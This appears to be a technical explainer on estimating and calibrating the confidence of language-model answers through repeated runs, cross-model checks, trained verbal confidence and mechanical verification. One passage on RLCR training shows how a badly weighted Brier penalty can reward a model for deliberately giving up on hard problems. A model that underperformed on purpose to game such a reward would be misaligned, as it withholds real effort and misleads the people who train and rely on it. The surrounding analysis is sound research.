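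*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, avoids this mistake by resampling whole groups of related results. To apply this method to a map, the developer draws questions with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, keeps all the runs for each question drawn, and recomputes the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. When Ding resampled questions this way, the 48% error rate for high-agreement answers from gpt-4.1 had an interval of 40% to 56%.

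Different questions can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) mentions reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests that translate one question into many languages. The developer should sample each group of related questions as a unit and keep the whole group in either the fitting set or the test set.

### When the map stops working

A map from agreement share to probability applies to one model, prompt, number of runs and kind of question, and changing any of these can make it wrong. The number of runs is the easiest to overlook. In the example with guessing, an answer that all three runs share is right 92% of the time, while one that all ten share is right more than 99.9% of the time, even though the agreement share is 1 in both cases. A system that stops sampling early therefore needs a map fitted to data collected with the same stopping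 rule.

The model and prompt matter at least as much. Among Ding's GPQA results, answers with an agreement share of at least 0.8 were right 50% of the time for gpt-4.1-nano and 72% for gpt-4.1-mini with chain of thought. In a smaller test with ten runs on each of 48 questions, the figure was 64% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a developer replaced gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-4.1 and kept the old map, the system would report a probability of 0.72 for answers that are right only 52% of the time. Its Brier score would be about 0.28, worse than if it reported 0.5 every time.

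A change in the questions can be impossible to detect without new labels. Suppose the shared basis in the two-answer example were sound for only 50% of the new questions instead of 80%. The runs would agree as often as before, but their unanimous answers would be right only half the time. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain from old labels and unlabelled new questions alone. For any method, there are two possible cases that look identical in the unlabelled data, and its average calibration error will be at least 0.25 in one of them.

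Afrin and Shihab also measured how well maps transfer, using language models that judge an answer and state the probability that it is correct. They tested 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarization. Platt maps fitted in the old domain did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled questions from the new domain. Each test used only 24 questions, and the judges stated their confidence instead of voting, so the exact rates may not apply to agreement. The results still suggest that a small number of labels from the new domain can be more useful than a larger number from the old one.

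A map from agreement to probability can become miscalibrated in a new domain even if overall accuracy stays the same. For example, a map might assign a probability of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half. In one domain, the two groups are right 25% and 75% of the time, so the map is perfectly calibrated. In another, they are right 75% and 25% of the time, so the map is off by 0.5 for both groups. Overall accuracy is 50% in both domains.

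Some confidence estimators still work after the model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator called CoCal and moved it between versions of a model from different stages of training. Its ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119, and its AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. The benefits were less consistent when the researchers applied CoCal to later versions of a model trained by a different method. Developers should therefore test an old calibration map on new labelled questions after every update, even a minor one.

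### Doing without labels

Labels can be expensive, so some researchers use agreement between runs as the target. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) draw two runs on each unlabelled question and record whether the answers match. They then use isotonic regression to map a confidence score for the first run, such as its token probabilities, to the chance of a match. Once they have fitted this map, the system needs only one run per question.

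This method estimates how likely another run is to agree with the answer, which Zollo and colleagues acknowledge is not the probability that it is correct. Let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let S be the probability that another run gives the same answer, and let C be the stated confidence. The calibration error then has a bound with two terms:

$$\big|E[Z \mid C] - C\big| \le \big|E[S \mid C] - C\big| + \big|E[Z - S \mid C]\big|$$

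More unlabelled questions shrink the first term but not the second, the gap between agreement and correctness. Zollo and colleagues found that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, and their method substantially improved calibration on them. The method would fail for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, where the average agreement share was 0.89 but the majority answer was right 48% of the time. Without labels, a developer can't tell whether agreement tracks correctness in their own case.

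### A statistical model of repeated answers

Another approach is to model how the runs produce their answers. Zhang and Martinez developed such a model for yes/no questions. It is a latent class model, meaning that it treats the right answer to each question as unknown and infers it from the pattern of votes. It has four parameters:

- π, the fraction of questions whose right answer is yes
- ε₀, the probability that a run returns yes when the right answer is no (the false acceptance rate)
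- ε₁, the probability that a run returns no when the right answer is yes (the false rejection rate)
- ρ, the correlation between two runs on the same question, given the right answer

The standard version assumes that the runs are independent given the truth, so the number of yes answers follows a binomial distribution for each of the two right answers. Zhang and Martinez instead give each question its own probability of a yes, drawn from a beta distribution with mean ε₀ or 1 − ε₁. The larger ρ is, the more these probabilities vary between questions. The number k of yes answers in N runs then follows a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

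$$k \sim (1-\pi)\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,\ \varepsilon_0 s,\ (1-\varepsilon_0)s\big) + \pi\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,\ (1-\varepsilon_1)s,\ \varepsilon_1 s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

After fitting the parameters, the developer can calculate the probability that the right answer is yes. This probability is the value of the second term at the observed k, divided by the sum of both terms at that k.

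Fitting all four parameters without labels generally requires at least five runs per question. With N runs, k can take N + 1 values whose probabilities sum to 1, so the data supply only N independent quantities. Four unknowns therefore need at least four runs. Even four can be too few, because the equations are polynomials and may have two valid solutions. Zhang and Martinez give this example:

| | π | ε₀ | ε₁ | ρ |
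|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second solution | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Before rounding, both solutions produce exactly the same distribution of yes counts over four runs, so no number of questions could distinguish them. A fifth run adds another equation, and Zhang and Martinez prove that the solution is then unique for almost all parameter values. If ρ is known, three runs are enough. Without labels, they must also assume that the model says yes more often when yes is right than when no is right. Otherwise, swapping the two kinds of question would fit the data equally well.

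They tested both versions on the judgments described earlier, in 42 settings that combined seven models, three prompts and two benchmark splits. In all 42, the binomial model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the total error rate, ε₀ + ε₁, every time, usually by about 0.31. Because the runs are highly correlated, most questions get nearly all yes or nearly all no answers. The binomial model can explain such unanimity only if the runs hardly ever make mistakes.

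The beta-binomial intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 90% of settings on the balanced split and 57% on the harder one. Most of the misses came from settings where the model answered yes at least as often when the correct answer was no as when it was yes, which violates the assumption above. The better coverage came with wide intervals, which averaged 0.53 in width on the balanced split, so a typical one included about half of all possible values.

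In simulations with known parameters, the beta-binomial model worked best at low correlations. With ten runs on each of 250 questions, its 95% intervals for the total error rate contained the true rate 95% of the time at ρ = 0.25 and 88% at 0.5, but only 56% at 0.75 and 36% at 0.9. Six of the seven real models had correlations above 0.7 under the standard prompt, so developers are likely to need the method at the high correlations where it is least reliable.

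Its estimates for individual questions depend mainly on the acceptance gap, which is how much more often the model says yes when yes is right than when no is right. These estimates separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.96 where the gap was above 0.8, and 0.48 where it was below 0.2. A few labels improve estimates of overall rates but not of individual questions. In settings with a gap of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the questions cut the average error in π from 0.29 to 0.03 but did not improve AUROC.

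The beta distribution is an assumption, and in the two-answer example it makes unanimous answers look more reliable than they are. A developer with a few hundred labelled questions is therefore usually better off fitting a map from agreement to probability. The latent class model is more useful for estimating error rates over a large unlabelled collection, provided that a small labelled sample shows a wide acceptance gap.

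### Grouping answers by meaning

An agreement share uses only the size of the largest group of answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the sizes of all the groups and is designed for free-form text. The system samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, usually according to a second language model. If p_c is the fraction of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

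$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, in various wordings, and Sydney four times. The entropy over meanings is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same city, even if that city were Sydney.

The measure therefore has the same weakness as the agreement share. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong when all the samples had the same meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58.

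In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such methods separately on self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if the answers from 15 sampled runs and one greedy run all meant the same thing. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only errors that varied between runs. The table gives the average AUROC across two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

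| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the model's internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy fell to about chance on self-consistent errors largely because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having no variation, while some of the right answers did vary. The other methods' results are more informative because this selection did not force them to fail. They all did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probe, which was trained on labelled answers, remained fairly accurate. Its average fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on the other.

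Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. The agreement share can therefore become less useful for detecting mistakes as models improve, because all runs agree on a growing fraction of the mistakes that remain.

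### Confidence stated in words

A system can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This takes only one run, but small models often state the same confidence regardless of the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

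Ding compared three measures of confidence for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence averaged over ten replies, and 0.19 for P(True). The differences were well within the margins of error, and stated confidence was usable on only 39 of the questions. Averaging the rankings from all three gave the lowest expected calibration error, 0.13 compared with 0.30 for agreement alone. Part of this improvement may be a coincidence, because average ranks centre on the middle of the scale and gpt-4.1-mini is right about half the time on GPQA.

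Stated confidence appears more useful in models that reason at length. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four such models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-OSS-120B. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities. But it still reflected the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness, which is also the main weakness of agreement. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence was the best of several methods for gpt-oss-20b, while a trained probe was generally best for the other two models.

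The evidence is less encouraging for AI agents, which work through many steps and use tools. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence four models stated during tasks of up to 50 steps. This stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining results from all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, so developers should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

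### Training a model to state its chances

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), called RLCR, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

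The second term is the Brier score. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but 0.2 if it states 1. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

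If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, training can favour giving up on hard problems. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty and the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem. An honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.3 now scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0. An honest attempt still scores above 0 on average when the chance of success is above one half. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Badly designed rewards reduced accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on the harder questions.

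Training with a sound reward can change which mistakes look confident. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the trained model's stated confidence was low on most of its errors, and it did not lose accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence expressed during reasoning. Training a model to output its own agreement share has been harder, at least for a small model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, an attempt with Gemma 3 4B failed as originally planned and worked only after a later change.

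Trained confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Brier reward on factual questions. The model's expected calibration error was 0.16 on questions similar to the training set and 0.33 on grade-school mathematics.

Agreement across repeated runs can be combined with the confidence a model has been trained to state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took a majority vote, usually over four runs, and averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the winning answer. A training method called CalibSFT reduced the expected calibration error of this average from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. An error of 0.18 is still large, but a developer can reduce it further by fitting a logistic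 regression to labelled questions, with the agreement share and the average stated confidence as inputs.

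## Seeking support that does not share the same errors

When a calibrated probability is too low to act on, more runs of the same model will rarely raise it much. The system needs a check that a wrong answer would probably fail. Whether a wrong answer would fail depends on what the check has in common with the run that produced the answer. The table lists seven checks, starting with those that have the most in common with the original run.

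| Check | What it shares with the first run | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Everything except the random choices in sampling | Slips | Misconceptions, misleading wording, missing facts |
| Reworded prompt | The model and the facts in the prompt | Answers that depend on phrasing or option order | Misconceptions, false facts in the prompt |
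| Different solution method | The model, the prompt and usually the reading of the question | A faulty step that belongs to one method | A misreading or false belief that both methods start from |
| Another model of the same family | The prompt and much of the training | Gaps and quirks of one version | Errors from the common training |
| Another developer's model | The prompt and probably much public training text | Errors from one developer's training | Widespread misconceptions, misleading questions |
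| New evidence | The model that reads it | False or outdated beliefs, missing facts | Misreadings of the evidence, errors in its source |
| Mechanical check, such as running code | The statement of what to check | Wrong calculations and invalid steps that lead to a failing answer | A misread problem, cases that the test leaves out |

The order is approximate, because a model from another developer can make the same mistakes as the first. Ranking by compute would give a different order. For example, substituting a number into an equation takes less compute than another run.

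Asking the same person again has similarly limited value. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people for numerical estimates, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. When the second guess came immediately, the gain was about a tenth of what a guess from another person would have added. After three weeks it was about a third, probably because people had partly forgotten their first guess. A separate run of a model has no access to the earlier answer, so it doesn't need a delay, but it still has the same knowledge and misconceptions.

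### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on its phrasing. *FormInv* (2026) used seven or eight paraphrases of each of 103 mathematical theorems, and a model's results varied with the wording for about 21% of the theorems. Similarly, Ding found that shuffling the order of the options often changed the majority answer.

If two prompts mean the same thing and get different answers, at least one answer is wrong. If the answers match, the system may learn little more than it would from repeating the prompt, particularly with a strong model. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception, found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered rephrased versions of a yes/no question almost entirely with "yes" or almost entirely with "no", while the weaker Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split. A model with a firm misconception would answer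 as consistently as one that knew the answer.

Rewording also carries over any false facts in the prompt, such as the mistyped distance in the bike-trip problem.

### Giving each run a different strategy

Asking for different solution methods seems a promising way to make errors less dependent on each other, because it changes more than the wording. Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates*, using AIMO 3, a competition that gives a system five hours on a single graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

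His system had gpt-oss-120b attempt each problem up to eight times at temperature 1, let it run Python code in each attempt, and chose an answer by a confidence-weighted vote. In the standard version, all eight attempts had the same prompt. In other versions, some or all attempts had a prompt to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall the usual techniques.

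| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight standard | 39.3 on average over 21 trials |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 39 |
| Eight classify | 36 |

Nitarach's experiment makes a large gain from mixing strategies unlikely, but it isn't enough to support his conclusions that mixing doesn't work and that more diversity gives worse results. He tried each mix only once at this temperature, and the standard version's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. All three mixes scored within one standard deviation of the standard average, two of them above it. Detecting a gain or loss of one problem would take dozens of trials per mix.

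He explains the result by arguing that a high temperature already makes the attempts' errors independent, so that different prompts have nothing left to improve. His evidence is a set of 19 correlation estimates, one for each of 19 cases in which some attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed. All 19 are negative. However, they are negative because of the formula he used, which for v right answers in N attempts is

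$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{v}{N}$$

Suppose four of eight attempts are right. The chance that two different attempts picked at random are both right is (4 × 3)/(8 × 7) = 0.214. The formula compares this with 0.5² = 0.25 and gives −0.143. Any other mixed result from eight attempts gives the same value, because substituting v/N for p̂ reduces the formula to −1/(N − 1). The estimates therefore depend only on the number of attempts. They also leave out problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, where shared errors would be most visible. Measuring the correlation requires a comparison across problems, as in the variance-ratio procedure.

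Nitarach's other explanation is more plausible. The alternative prompts seem weaker than the standard one, since using any of them for all eight attempts gave a score below the standard average. If so, mixing them in makes attempts less accurate on average, which can cancel any benefit from more varied errors. The strategies also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If every method requires the same lemma and the model has it wrong, all of them will fail.

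The experiment measured only how many problems the vote solved. Agreement between different methods could still be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement between identical prompts, even if both votes solve the same number of problems. Testing this would require comparing the accuracy of unanimous answers under the two set-ups, which Nitarach did not do.

Nitarach's results suggest that recognising right answers could help more than changing the prompt. The competition's hosts estimated that at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, whereas the best of his 21 standard votes got 42. Part of this gap comes from using 20 attempts instead of eight, and the rest comes from problems where a wrong answer outvoted a right one. He suggests using code to check candidate answers against the problem's constraints, but he didn't try it.

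### Asking about related facts

For factual questions, a system can ask about facts related to the answer instead of repeating the question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Illusions of Confidence?* to look for fragile knowledge behind perfectly consistent answers.

In one study, researchers took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 of its runs. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the researchers added misleading context, such as remarks from other agents who favoured a different Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis, the model's accuracy on the questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

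To predict which answers would hold up, they asked about eight related facts per question on average and computed a neighbourhood-consistency score:

$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here p̂₀ is the fraction of runs that answer the original question correctly, and p̂₁ to p̂ₘ are the same fractions for the m related questions. Suppose a model always answers the original question and two related questions correctly, but answers two other related questions correctly only half the time. The score is then (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.71, although self-consistency alone would give a perfect score.

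Among consistently answered questions, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one test where simulated peers made misleading remarks, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 82.4% in the high group and 70.8% in the low group. The other three models showed a similar gap. Answers with well-known neighbours were therefore more robust, even though the model had repeated its answers almost perfectly in both groups.

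This experiment covered only questions that the model initially got right, so it provides evidence about how fragile those answers are but doesn't show that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Computing the score also requires known answers to the related questions. Without them, a system can still look for contradictions, for example by asking when an official's term began, when it ended and how long it lasted. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers may all follow from one mistaken belief.

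The results fit the AIMO 3 study, because identifying a weak answer is a different task from improving a vote. Rewording a question or asking related ones can show that a unanimous answer deserves less confidence without providing a better answer.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Another model has different weights, and its agreement is more informative if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, whose questions have four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

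These matches reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose a first model has a 0.8 probability of answering a four-option question correctly. A second model is right 85% of the time when the first is right, and wrong 60% of the time when the first is wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85/(0.6 × 0.333) = 4.25 and would raise the probability that the first model is right to 0.94. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.85/(0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 2.4 and the probability rises only to 0.90.

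Two models from the same company matched on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. Mistakes in the answer key, which make correct answers look like shared errors, could explain part of this. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted their wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. Having a second model grade an answer therefore doesn't avoid shared errors.

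In other experiments, errors from different models were less correlated than errors from repeated runs of one model, but still not independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between errors was about 0.91 for two answers from the same model and about 0.59 for answers from two different models. By the formula for the effective number of runs, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.7.

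Forecasting errors can be even more closely related. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation was about as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data.

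### Choosing a second model

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In the Fermi experiment, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated with each other than with models from other families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from the Gemma family did not share fewer errors with a judge from the Qwen family. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more similar to the Gemma judge's than to the smaller Qwen judge's.

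Other tests do find that models from the same family are more likely to succeed and fail on the same questions. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. On one benchmark, the correlation between which questions two models got right averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Using different models from the same family can still reduce shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), models followed a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and tried to understand their teammates. In 9.0% of cases, copies of one Claude Opus model jointly misread a teammate who had received a hint. The rate was 7.5% for a mixture of four Claude models, although they were less accurate individually.

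A developer should therefore choose a second model by its errors on labelled questions. The most useful figures are how often it is also wrong when the first model is wrong, and how often the two then give the same wrong answer. In the fact-checking study, the set-up whose errors were least similar to those of the judge it replaced improved results by 10.0 percentage points, while the set-up with the most similar errors improved them by 3.0. This is the expected pattern, but six set-ups are too few to establish a general rule.

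### Voting across models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

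The figures show less dependence than this suggests. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would give a figure well above one third. With only two failing models, for example, it would average 67%. The vote also gave equal weight to models whose accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and a vote among such unequal models can lose to the best one even if their errors are independent. This vote still beat the models' average accuracy of 74.6% by nearly 10 points.

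At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The researchers take the 98.4% figure as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but it can't show how much knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

Voting across models can beat the best of them if their errors differ in the right way. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, the vote beat the best model only after the researchers tuned the prompts. The vote's F1 score was 0.72 before tuning, compared with 0.77 for the best model, and 0.86 afterward, compared with 0.84. F1 combines the fraction of flagged packages that are relevant with the fraction of relevant packages that are flagged. The paper estimated that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, which was probably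 too low.

Some of those five models flagged too much and others too little. One found 90% of the relevant packages but wrongly flagged 45% of the irrelevant ones, while another found only 39% but wrongly flagged 6%. A vote can balance these opposite tendencies. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned the prompts and calculated the scores on the same 390 packages.

Giving each family of models one vote prevents several related models from outvoting the rest, but can give weak families too much influence. On one image benchmark, Bugaud found that the majority overruled the best model's correct answer on 2.5% of questions. Giving each family one vote corrected about a quarter of these errors. It also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on easy questions that made up nearly half the benchmark, so the overall effect was close to zero. A method that accounted for both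 family size and accuracy gained between 0.17 and 0.31 points over an accuracy-weighted vote on three benchmarks.

To save money, a system can ask a second model only when the first model's repeated answers differ. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on each of 1,001 questions about short videos and passed the 207 questions with differing answers to Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for the best Gemini run to 68.4%, or about 14 more correct answers. Claude received 24 still images per video instead of the video itself, so the gain may come from the different input as much as from the different model.

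This rule cannot correct a mistake that Gemini made in all three runs, because it accepts unanimous answers without checking them. A developer who wants to catch self-consistent errors also needs to send some unanimous answers to the second model, ideally those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Looking for new evidence

Some questions require facts that no model in the group has. Two of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark referred to a resolution missing from the prompt, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe was too recent for the models' training data. More runs or models would only produce more guesses, but retrieving the resolution and the ruling would supply the missing facts.

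Evidence from outside the model can also raise the probability above the limit that repetition can reach, which was 0.80 in the two-answer example. Suppose the system then finds a document that supports the same answer, and its author is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 36:1 and the probability to 0.97.

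The full ratio applies only if the document's errors are independent of the model's. If the model learned its answer from that document, or from a page that copied it, finding the document again adds much less evidence. The model can also misread new evidence in the same way on every run. A system can reduce this risk by having a person or a different model check whether the passage supports the answer.

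### Substituting a solution into the equation

A mechanical check follows fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on whether the model finds its own answer convincing. Suppose a prompt asks for the smallest solution of

$$\sqrt{2x+3} = x$$

Squaring both sides of √(2x + 3) = x gives x² − 2x − 3 = 0, which has the solutions 3 and −1. A run that stops here answers −1. But squaring can introduce false solutions. Putting −1 into the original equation gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, while 3 gives 3 on both sides, so the right answer is 3. Another run could easily repeat the mistake, but substitution exposes it.

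To compare the two checks, suppose that the model's answers to equations like this are right with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A second run repeats a right answer 90% of the time and, because many of the mistakes are systematic, a wrong answer 60% of the time. A substitution program accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. It may reject a right answer because of rounding, or accept a wrong one that solves the equation but isn't the solution the question asked for.

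| Result | Probability if the answer is right | Probability if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run agrees | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.857 |
| Second run disagrees | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Substitution succeeds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.997 |
| Substitution fails | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.039 |

Even if every further run had a ratio of 1.5, it would take 12 matching runs to provide as much evidence as one successful substitution. In practice the ratio shrinks with each matching run, so even an unlimited number of runs might not be enough. A failed substitution is also much more informative than a disagreement between runs, because it shows that the particular answer being tested is almost certainly wrong.

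The check is weaker when the model writes the equation itself, as in a word problem. Suppose the answer is still right with probability 0.8, but a quarter of the wrong answers are correct solutions to a wrong equation. Those answers pass the substitution as often as right ones do, so a wrong answer now passes with probability 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.255. The likelihood ratio falls from 99 to 0.99/0.255 = 3.9, and a successful substitution raises the probability that the answer is right only to 0.94. Software tests have the same weakness if the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, because it may have misread the specification both times.

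Running the substitution again would give the same result, so the system should check whether the equation is right. Suppose a different model reads the word problem and writes its own equation. This equation matches the original 95% of the time if the original is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If the two equations match, the probability that the answer is right rises from 0.94 to 0.985.

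## Weighing earlier conclusions that the model reads back

A model that returns to a question often has its own earlier conclusion in its input. It may recheck an answer at the end of a chain of thought, review a draft in a new prompt, find an old conclusion in a memory file, or read reports from other copies of itself. In each case the earlier answer can influence the new one, so a match between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate runs.

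### Why a second pass counts for less

A fresh run draws its answer a from p(a | x), where x is the question. A second pass draws from p(a | x, y), where y is the text of the first pass, including its answer. If the model only restates the conclusion in y, the answers were certain to match whether or not that conclusion is correct, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

Most second passes probably fall between restating the answer and starting again. A simple way to describe this is with a carry-over rate c, the probability that the second pass just keeps the first answer. Otherwise it behaves like a fresh run. If a fresh run would match a right first answer with probability f_R and a wrong one with probability f_W, a matching second pass has the likelihood ratio

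$$\frac{c+(1-c)f_R}{c+(1-c)f_W}$$

In the two-answer example, where a single run is right with probability 0.74, f_R is 0.878 and f_W is 0.654. A matching fresh run raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.793, while a matching second pass with a carry-over rate of 0.7 raises it only to 0.754.

A second pass is more informative when it changes the answer. If the model is equally likely to carry over right and wrong answers, a changed answer is as informative as a disagreement between two fresh runs, and lowers the probability that the first answer is right from 0.74 to 0.5. But the second pass changes the answer on only about 5% of questions, compared with 18% for disagreements between fresh runs, so rechecking exposes fewer mistakes.

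A developer can estimate the carry-over rate by writing a wrong answer into the context as if the model had produced it. If fresh runs give that answer 30% of the time and second passes keep it 79% of the time, the carry-over rate is (0.79 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.7. The developer should repeat the test with right answers, because a model that keeps right answers more often than wrong ones is a better checker than the simple formula assumes.

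The carry-over rate also depends on how the model checks its answer. In the bike-trip problem, a model that has just answered 40 might reread its subtraction and miss the same 15 miles again. If it instead adds up the three parts of the trip, it gets 20 + 40 + 15 = 75 miles, which contradicts the 60 in the question. This check can expose the mistake even though the model still sees its first answer.

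Notes in memory make double counting easy because a note may record a conclusion without recording how the model reached it. Suppose a system saves an answer with probability 0.74 and then, each time it reads the note, treats it as a new, independent run. The first reading would raise the probability to 0.89 and the second to 0.96, without any further work on the question.

A report from another copy of the model also counts as a second pass if that copy read the first answer before giving its own.

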